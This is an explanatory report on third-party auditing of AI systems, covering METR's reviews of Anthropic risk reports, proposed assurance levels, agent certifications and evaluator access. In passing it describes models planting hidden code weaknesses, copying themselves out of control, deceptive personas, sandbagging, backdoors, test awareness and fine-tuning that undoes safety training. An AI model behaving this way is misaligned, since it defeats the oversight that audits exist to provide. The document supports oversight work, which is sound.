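# Third-party audits of AI systems and the sharing of safety information

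## What is a third-party AI audit, and what problem is it meant to solve?

In a third-party AI audit, a body that is neither the developer nor the developer's customer checks an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. These audits cover ordinary business software, such as tools that screen job applicants, as well as the models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI. The aim is assurance, meaning justified confidence that a claim about a system or an organisation is true.

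### The information gap

Most people who rely on an AI system cannot check whether it is safe. A bank that buys access to a model sees only the model's outputs. The developer knows how it trained the model, which tests the model failed and what its staff disagreed about before release, but it also makes more money when it describes the model favorably. Its statement that the model is safe is therefore weak evidence on its own, even when the statement is true.

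Developers test their models and publish many of the results. But *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reported in January that nobody was forcing them to follow any particular standard, and customers and governments had to trust what the companies wrote about their own tests.

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report, a developer's written assessment of the dangers its models pose and its measures against them. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it added that exceeding two overall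 seemed plausible. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, had read the private version and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to two, and readers who had only the public version could not have found that out.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-assessment is weak partly because developers do not fully understand the systems they build, and close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts. Launch dates also put pressure on safety staff to test less or sign off early. An outside auditor brings fresh skepticism and has no launch to protect, though it may feel pressure to please its client. The paper's cautionary example is the Boeing 737 MAX, where too much self-certification let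 commercial pressure override safety concerns.

Audits are also meant to address an economic problem. A careful developer spends money on precautions, while a careless one can make the same claims at lower cost. If buyers can't tell the two apart, the careful developer isn't rewarded for its spending, and the market drifts towards careless developers, which economists call adverse selection. A credible audit would let buyers see the difference.

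Developers have good reasons to keep some information about their AI systems secret, since it would help competitors or people trying to break a model's safeguards. Much of the rest means little to anyone but a specialist. Auditors can read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can use. Those who rely on that conclusion must trust the auditor instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the auditor is competent and free to report what it finds.

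### Who counts as a third party

Other industries classify audits by who conducts them. The American National Standards Institute's guide *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained* defines a first-party audit as an organisation's examination of itself, a second-party audit as a customer's examination of a supplier, and a third-party audit as an examination by an independent body with no direct relationship to either.

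All three kinds exist in AI. When Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed it as a first party, and METR reviewed it from outside as a third party. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a second-party example, in which public bodies that buy AI products may need to check them for bias.

Sources disagree about whether an auditor hired by the developer counts as a third party. In 2018 Facebook engaged a nonprofit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess how its entry into Myanmar had affected human rights, and Raji and colleagues treat this as a third-party audit. Under the definitions in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), it would be a second-party audit, because a third party has no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired outsider an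 "external" auditor and uses "third-party" for regulators, journalists and nonprofits that the audited organisation has not hired. Raji and colleagues note that investigations by journalists and academics are not conventionally called audits, despite what they have exposed.

The strict definitions have a point, since a paid auditor has a reason to be lenient. But the strictest would exclude almost every examination of a frontier developer's confidential material, because developers hold that material and usually give outsiders access by private contract. It seems better to count any separate outside body as a third party, hired or not, and to consider payment when judging how independent the auditor is. The proposals and agreements of 2026 mostly use the term in this wider sense.

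### Evaluation, red teaming, certification and research access

People often use "audit" for several related activities, including evaluation, which tests what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. An auditor may use the resulting measurements as evidence, but they don't settle whether a company kept a promise or met a standard.

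Red teaming is a deliberate attack on a system to find its weak points. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. If the attacks had found nothing, that would have shown only that one person couldn't find a vulnerability in three weeks.

After a successful audit, a certification body can certify that an organisation conforms to a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. This standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work, so a certificate is weak evidence about how any particular model will behave.

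Research access lets outsiders study a system to answer their own questions. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives academic researchers this kind of access. Whatever researchers publish, they don't have to give an overall judgment of the system.

These distinctions are blurry in the literature. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for all of them. The difference matters most when a company announces that outsiders have tested its model. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, so their testing fell far short of an audit of the company's safety claims.

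### The five parts of an audit

Every audit has a claim, a criterion, evidence, a conclusion and a reader. In a financial audit, a company's directors prepare accounts and claim that they give a fair picture of the business. The criterion is the set of accounting rules that applies to the company. The auditor gathers evidence by sampling invoices, confirming bank balances and testing the company's internal controls, then gives a conclusion in a signed opinion. The readers are shareholders, lenders and anyone else deciding whether to trust the accounts.

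Accountants have formalised much of this. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), distinguishes the practitioner who does the checking, the party responsible for the information, and the intended users. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party, such as a company's board when it wants a check on its own managers. The glossary in the *2009 Auditing Handbook* defines an assurance engagement as one intended to raise the confidence of such users.

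METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has the same five parts. The claim, made by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), was that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in unwanted ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this might happen, such as a model planting hidden weaknesses in code or copying itself out of the company's control. They also argued more generally that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and was unlikely to hold dangerous goals that stayed stable from one conversation to the next.

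For each claim, METR checked whether Anthropic had given adequate information and reasoned rigorously, and then whether METR itself agreed. It graded problems as minor, significant or critical, with critical problems being those likely to change the key conclusion. The evidence included an unredacted copy of the report, the draft internal review, sample data from earlier tests, written answers and interviews with staff. METR also had Anthropic fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected to rely on in its judgement, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

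METR agreed that the risk was low. It agreed with fourteen of the sixteen claims in its summary tables and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not make obvious. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues. The public got a redacted version of Anthropic's report, so METR compared it with the original and judged that the redactions were accurately marked and, on balance, justified.

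The criterion is the weakest part of the AI example. A financial auditor applies rules that somebody else wrote, but METR wrote its own test of a good argument, and a different reviewer might have written another. Nearly a year later, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. A badly chosen criterion can also make a good result worthless. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, citing a civil liberties organisation's test method. At the time it faced legal action over where it had obtained its pictures of faces, which an accuracy test doesn't address.

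If a company says only that it "thought about safety" before release, an auditor has nothing worth verifying. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors of frontier developers to judge company practices against outside standards as well as check the companies' own statements. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence a given audit can support. Financial auditors have long faced an "expectations gap", in which the public tends to take an audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, although the auditor has promised something much more modest.

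### Some facts about AI development

An AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so many frontier developers keep them secret and sell access to the model instead. Some companies publish the weights for anyone to copy.

During training, a developer saves versions of the model called checkpoints. Comparing them can show when an ability or unwanted behavior appeared. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early checkpoints and about what Anthropic had done in response, questions that someone testing only the finished model would not have known to ask.

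Internal deployment is a company's use of a model inside its own operations, often before any public release. An audit confined to products on sale would miss this use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the companies' most capable internal models for the assessment, along with non-public information about how staff used them.

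Developers report their findings in two main kinds of document. A system card usually accompanies a release and describes the model's properties, test results and risks. A risk report argues that some danger is as low as the developer believes. An auditor can check many statements in a system card one at a time, but for a risk report the auditor must also judge whether the reasoning is sound. As of late 2025, system cards varied a lot in quality. Some mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and many didn't explain how the testing worked.

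Developers keep adjusting models and the software around them after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

### Information in, findings out

An auditor with only public information can add expertise but can't close the information gap between developers and the public. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) therefore proposed giving third-party auditors privileged, secured access to private information so they could check developers' claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness.

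The findings then have to reach people outside the company. A company may improve its product after reading a confidential audit, but the public learns nothing from it. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a maker of hiring software that engaged the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. Publication went through HireVue, and conflicting accounts of the audit followed.

Published findings can be uncomfortable for the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A review can also accompany changes to the developer's own document. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and expected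 Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the changes anticipated in the updated review.

But an auditor's verdict can also be published without most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That's a legitimate concern, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions. Still, an outside expert who doubts METR's conclusion has little evidence to check it against. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

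Rules on sharing information should therefore be considered together with auditing, because they determine what an auditor can learn and what others can learn from the auditor.

### From algorithm audits to the agreements of 2026

Outsiders did most of the early audits of algorithms without the company's help. Nandi reports that Latanya Sweeney of Harvard entered names into Google and found that a Black-sounding name was a quarter more likely than a white-sounding one to bring up an ad hinting at an arrest record. In 2018 the Gender Shades study, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found that they made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The US government's regular tests of facial recognition had not measured such differences. When its testers measured them, they found that some groups were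 up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

New York's city council required bias audits of hiring tools, and proposals for deeper access came at about the same time, but auditing methods developed more slowly. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* noted in 2020 that nobody had yet established techniques and best practices for auditing AI systems, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* made a similar point about the lack of norms in 2024.

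Attention then moved to frontier developers. California passed its frontier AI transparency law, SB 53, in 2025, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects the state's implementation of it to matter well beyond California. Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their assurance levels. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing standards but does not intend to conduct audits. It had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal.

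On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He proposed that embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the companies with staff-like access, should verify the slowdown. State laws, including one in Illinois, also began to address outside audits, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares the auditors' future role to that of financial accounting firms. In December, the six companies in a White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

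## What do different AI audits examine, and how sure can they be?

An auditor can examine an AI model, a product that uses the model, or the organisation behind either one. Suppose an airline handles refunds with an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. A software company built the agent on a frontier developer's model. An auditor of the model might test whether it will help with a cyberattack. An auditor of the product might test whether a customer can talk the agent into paying a refund the airline doesn't owe. An auditor of the software company would ask who approves changes to the agent, who reads the complaints and who can switch it off.

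### What each kind of audit misses

Tests of a model leave out the system around it. The refund agent's behavior also depends on the software company's instructions, the payment systems it can reach and the filters on its inputs and outputs. Brundage and colleagues point out that safe components don't necessarily make a safe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that takes many steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.

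An audit of the product covers more of this, but only for the version the auditor tested. The software company may later give the agent a new tool, loosen a filter, or send some customers to a different model.

For a frontier developer, a product audit has two further gaps. First, the company also has research models, partner previews, customer-specific versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a good result for its best-known product may not hold for its riskiest system. Second, the company may guard its public service well but its stored weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

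An audit of the organisation can catch these problems, because the auditor asks what systems exist and who is responsible for them. But it can easily become a review of paperwork. Staff may ignore a sensible release policy, or follow it and still release a model that fails in a way nobody expected.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole from an examination of a part. They want audits of frontier developers to focus mainly on the company, examining its models, systems, computing hardware and governance together. The hardware matters because records of how a company uses its chips can reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that the auditor wasn't told about.

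### Audits of ordinary organisations

Most organisations that buy or sell AI will never need an audit of that kind. They are more likely to encounter a management certificate, a security report with agent testing attached, or a statistical test for bias.

#### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), requires an organisation that provides or uses AI to establish and keep improving an AI management system, meaning a set of policies, responsibilities and procedures. A certification body audits the organisation against these requirements. A companion standard (ISO/IEC, 2025) governs certification bodies' work, including the first audit, later surveillance audits, recertification and the withdrawal of certificates.

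A certificate shows that an outside body found the required management system in place within a stated scope. The organisation sets that scope itself, under clause 4.3 of the standard, which Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) adopts word for word. So a buyer should check that the scope includes the part of the company that makes the product. The standard doesn't set a test that the product must pass, so even a company certified for that part could sell a refund agent that customers easily trick.

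#### SOC 2 with AIUC-1

Many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and licensed independent accountants use them to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The AICPA is revising the criteria, and the comment period ends on 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

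A SOC 2 examination can show, for example, that a software company restricts access to customer data. It doesn't cover risks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched a certification called AIUC-1 in 2025 to address those risks. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the certification has more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

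In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. AIUC retests the agent every quarter. The partners call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), the AIUC-1 part usually takes four to eight weeks. The company and the auditor first agree on which agents the audit will cover. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and helps the company close them. It then attacks the agents with realistic scenarios, looking for invented facts, leaked data, unsafe actions and harmful outputs. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence. Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited for this, collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC does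 the technical testing and issues the certificate.

AIUC-1 certification gives a buyer evidence that a management certificate lacks, because testers have tried to make the agent misbehave. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes thousands of scenarios drawn from real incidents. If an agent handled 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure, a standard statistical rule would give 95% confidence that its true failure rate on scenarios of that kind was below about 0.1%. That result is useful, but it would still allow up to about 1,000 failures in a million similar attacks, and it would not measure the failure rate for other kinds of attack.

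An audit's scope can also be narrow. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent, tools and data to certify. Suppliers can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society with documents alone. The certificate reflects the annual audit, so buyers have to ask for the latest quarterly test results. If the supplier changes the agent the day after a test, the new version could run for three months before anyone outside the company tests it.

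Desai (2026), chief executive of Schellman, which sells these audits, warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement. She also warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls it reviews. This second warning seems to apply to AIUC-1, because AIUC helps companies close gaps before testing them. A separate firm reviews the evidence, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because AIUC still runs the tests.

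#### Statistical bias audits

Robert Seamans of New York University proposes a role for "AI auditors" in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, using the example of hiring software that reads résumés. A statistical bias audit of such a tool compares how often it selects people from different groups. The auditor divides the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied, then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The result is the impact ratio, which New York City's law on hiring tools requires auditors to report.

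If a tool selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

The number of applicants matters as much as the ratio. If only 20 women had applied and the tool had selected six, the ratio would again be 0.75. At the men's rate, the expected number would be eight, give or take about two, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 1,000 women, the expected number would be 400, give or take about 15, so chance is not a plausible explanation for only 300 being selected.

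A good ratio shows that the tool selected the measured groups at similar rates in the data the auditor used. It doesn't measure whether the tool picks suitable people, so a lottery with enough applicants would almost always pass. A tool could also select men and women at equal rates while rejecting most of the qualified women, or mistreat a group that the employer never recorded.

### What frontier AI auditing would add

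All of these audits are limited when the product depends on someone else's model. The software company can document its own controls, but it usually can't inspect the model's training or the security of its weights. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system.

One proposal defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's statements and practices, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. It counts general-purpose AI as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best available on a broad set of tests. The proposal covers companies that train such systems or significantly extend what they can do. It mostly leaves out models whose weights anyone can download, because access to those poses different problems.

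The auditors would consider four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or work on biological weapons
- behavior that nobody intended, from deleting important files to escaping human control
- failures of information security, including theft of weights and tampering with models
- harms that arise from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

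The authors checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near-harms. The four categories covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as driverless cars, or did not cause very significant harm. This is reassuring about harms that people notice and report one at a time, but it is weaker evidence about slow changes, which rarely produce an "incident". The authors deliberately exclude some slow changes, including the loss of human skills and the transformation of the economy.

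### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) can apply to unfavorable findings as well as favorable ones, so an auditor could in principle be very sure that a company's safeguards are terrible. The idea of assurance levels comes from fields such as accounting, where reviewers give either "limited" or "reasonable" assurance depending on how much they checked.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could still miss |
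|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, plus a small amount of internal information | Most of the company's statements | Abilities that take skill to bring out, practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of one or more systems, samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents and interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
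| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, training data, relevant internal messages, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampered monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in the cryptography |

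At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, tries briefly to get past the safeguards, and interviews a few key people. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues concede that some professions wouldn't call this an audit.

The biggest practical change comes at AAL-2, where the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's tests, looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and checks that the model it examines is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to hide a training run could probably still do so.

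AAL-3 auditors would follow major training runs and releases as they happen. An AAL-4 audit is designed for a company, or a country, that is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced visits, offer rewards to whistleblowers and destroy samples of hardware to look for tampering. The paper borrows this level from arms control and suggests it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

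Because findings can go out of date quickly, auditors would, under this proposal, reassess a company's governance once or twice a year, review major events such as releases as they happen, and monitor fast-changing behavior automatically. A conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level after an important change. There is no consensus yet on which changes count as important, so a company and its auditor could reasonably disagree about whether a finding still held.

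Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as a minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. As an illustration, they suggest that this group might include any company that came within three months of the best available performance during the previous year. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-year, given investment in common methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they were less certain about these dates, which depended on large investments starting soon. METR's pilot at four companies in early 2026 had some features of AAL-2, but it covered only the risks from AI agents inside those companies, much less than the full scope above.

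Very rough estimates put the cost of an audit at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Frontier developers could afford those sums, but finding enough qualified people may be harder.

### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that "no more than 40 people can copy the model weights". An auditor would first have to find out what this means. "Can" might refer to people with permission, or to everyone who would succeed if they tried. "The model weights" might mean those of the main product, or of every model and checkpoint the company has kept.

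At AAL-1, the company gives the auditor a list of 38 names and a signed statement from its head of security. The auditor reads the access policy, compares the list with an organisation chart and asks an engineer how people get permission. If the policy gave access to a team of 60, the auditor would probably notice. If nothing looks wrong, the auditor can report that it found nothing to contradict the claim for this one system, but it has no good way of knowing whether the list is complete.

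At AAL-2, the auditor takes the permission records directly from a sample of storage systems. It finds the 38 employees, but also four contractors who can restore backups and two administrators who can give themselves access. That makes 44 people, so the claimed limit of 40 is false. The auditor also checks whether former employees have lost their permissions, and asks staff in several departments how they would get a copy in a hurry. After the company removes the extra permissions, the auditor can confirm the limit for the systems it sampled. It may still not know about a copy on a research cluster that the company forgot or chose not to mention.

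At AAL-3, the auditor has an inventory of every model and every place that holds its weights, including any data centre that a customer controls. Automatic alerts report each change in permissions, so the auditor would quickly learn if a 41st person gained access. Computing records should reveal any large training run whose weights are missing from the inventory. The auditor can also have specialists try to copy the weights from an account that shouldn't be able to reach them. The main remaining worry is that the company's administrators could have altered the software that sends the alerts.

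At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that they might have. The company can't rewrite the logs without leaving traces, hardware checks confirm which software the machines are running, and separate teams inspect the buildings unannounced. A hidden 41st person would need to defeat several of these measures at once. Even so, an employee might have copied the weights before the logging began, and anyone with that copy can make more. An outside attacker might know of a software flaw that nobody else has found. If the "can" in the claim includes such people, no auditor could prove it completely.

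None of the four audits would establish that 40 is a small enough number, either. That depends on who might try to steal the weights and how much damage they could do with them, so the auditor would need a security standard to judge the number against.

### The developers' more cautious view

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's members, companies that develop frontier models, use outside assessors. It gives outsiders a much smaller role than the Brundage proposal does, though it was published five months earlier and explicitly leaves aside AI auditing in the broader sense. In its account, outside assessors "complement – but do not replace" internal work, and developers bring them in where appropriate, at the times and depths that seem most useful.

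The forum describes three jobs for outside assessors. One is to confirm the developer's own work. An assessor may repeat important tests, especially where a result fell just short of a danger threshold, and may find scoring mistakes or results that change with small differences in wording. Exact repetition is difficult because the assessor needs almost the same model and the full original procedure, and because models can answer the same question differently each time. The assessor can instead review a test's design and ask, for example, whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or only knowledge of biology. This review won't catch mistakes in how the company ran the test.

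An assessor can also review the whole argument that a model is safe, from evidence to conclusion, as METR did for Anthropic in 2025. This can expose circular reasoning, or the mistake of treating a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety. But the assessor relies on the documents' description of the safeguards, which may work differently under attack.

Outsiders can also test the model with their own methods, including deliberate attacks. A conclusion is more credible if independent teams reach it using different methods. But the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and attackers may find the worst weaknesses only after release. Lastly, outsiders can provide expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. This may make the developer's tests much better, but it isn't an audit, because the outsiders are helping to produce the evidence rather than checking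 it.

The forum has a good case on several points. Internal teams know their systems far better than outside auditors do. Few outside organisations can do audits well, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare. Requiring a deep audit of every model would occupy scarce experts with systems that pose little danger.

The problem is who decides what is "appropriate". The forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, but the developer usually estimates that distance itself. If a company's tests underestimate its model, the company will also arrange too little of the outside checking most likely to reveal the mistake. The forum also allows sufficiently independent employees to carry out some of the open-ended testing. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal auditors independent enough to provide credible assurance,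 and they seem right, at least when the purpose is to convince outsiders.

The case for the assurance levels is also incomplete. Brundage and colleagues cite government institutes in Britain and the United States that found problems before release, which developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside testing is worth doing, and the forum would agree, but it doesn't show that an AAL-2 audit finds enough extra problems to justify its cost over AAL-1. The paper doesn't directly compare the two. As long as frontier audits lack agreed criteria, even a very thorough auditor may only establish that a company met a weak standard. Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and AIUC, so the proposal would create work for some of them, just as the forum's approach suits its member companies.

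On balance, a minimum level of auditing that developers can't waive looks justified, and AAL-1 is cheap enough to serve as one. AAL-2 is a sensible next step for the leading companies, mainly because the auditor no longer has to rely on what the company says. The higher levels are still at the research stage.

Audits with the same AAL grade can also differ widely. Brundage and colleagues class METR's 2025 review of Anthropic as AAL-1, although METR had access to confidential documents and staff, which sounds like AAL-2. Another AAL-1 audit might consist of three weeks of testing through an ordinary interface, plus a few documents. Brundage and colleagues also ask that every audit report state its scope, exclusions and reasoning, which may prove more useful than the grade because readers need to know which kind of audit was done.

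## How much access does an outside evaluator need?

Most outside evaluators of frontier models have had black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that a rigorous audit needs more, and much of the later debate about access starts from that paper.

The main argument for giving evaluators more access is that they can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. They have to guess which inputs matter, and they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that only a particular trigger sets off. A test can prove that a failure exists, but finding none doesn't show what the model would do with all the other inputs.

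Black-box results can also mislead. The evaluator can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output testing. That seems right about source code, which reveals little about a model whose behavior depends on its learned weights, but it isn't an argument against inspecting the weights.

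*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a better case for black-box access as the minimum for any audit of a trained model. Black-box testing examines the real system, works on any kind of model, is easy to repeat and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also says black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, a claim that is much harder to defend now that models often recognise when they are being tested.

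### What each kind of access adds

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. An evaluator with black-box access can test whether the model helps when asked, and might find that it refuses a thousand requests in a row.

Grey-box access lets an evaluator see some of the numbers behind the output, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. The evaluator can then measure how close the model came to complying with a request it refused. If the model would start its reply with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" once in 100,000 attempts, an evaluator who sent a thousand requests would have a 99% chance of never seeing it happen, but could read the probability from a single request with grey-box access.

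White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes an input) and the gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output. It can help an evaluator find out whether a model contains information that its answers don't reveal. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. A white-box evaluator can check whether the activations contain any trace of the user being conservative or liberal. Finding none would be much stronger evidence that the model isn't pandering than comparing its answers, which is all a black-box evaluator can do. The methods for reading activations are still imperfect, so an evaluator may miss something.

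Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples, helps show whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This matters most if someone might steal the weights, or if customers can fine-tune the model themselves. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts its simpler forms as grey-box, which makes sense because a developer can offer them without revealing the weights.

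Developers can also give evaluators access to versions without safeguards. A "helpful-only" model hasn't had the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the developer can switch off the filters around it too. Comparing versions shows which safeguard prevents harmful responses. If the helpful-only model gives good instructions for making a weapon, then the developer's claim that the model lacks this ability is false, and the product's safety depends on its refusals and filters. Fine-tuning is less conclusive, because the new examples might teach the model something it didn't know.

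Training data and records help explain where an ability came from. In this case, the evaluator would want to know how much weapons-relevant biology got past the developer's data filters. Researchers who examined some widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content that others had overlooked.

Internal documents show what the company already knew. If its own biologists got much better results from the model than the outsiders did, the outsiders' low score means little. OpenAI once gave METR a formal assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is useful, but METR could have checked this for itself if it had had the full internal reports.

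Without enough computing resources, an evaluator can't measure how often a rare failure happens. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations. An ordinary customer account may not allow that many, and long agent tasks are expensive to repeat.

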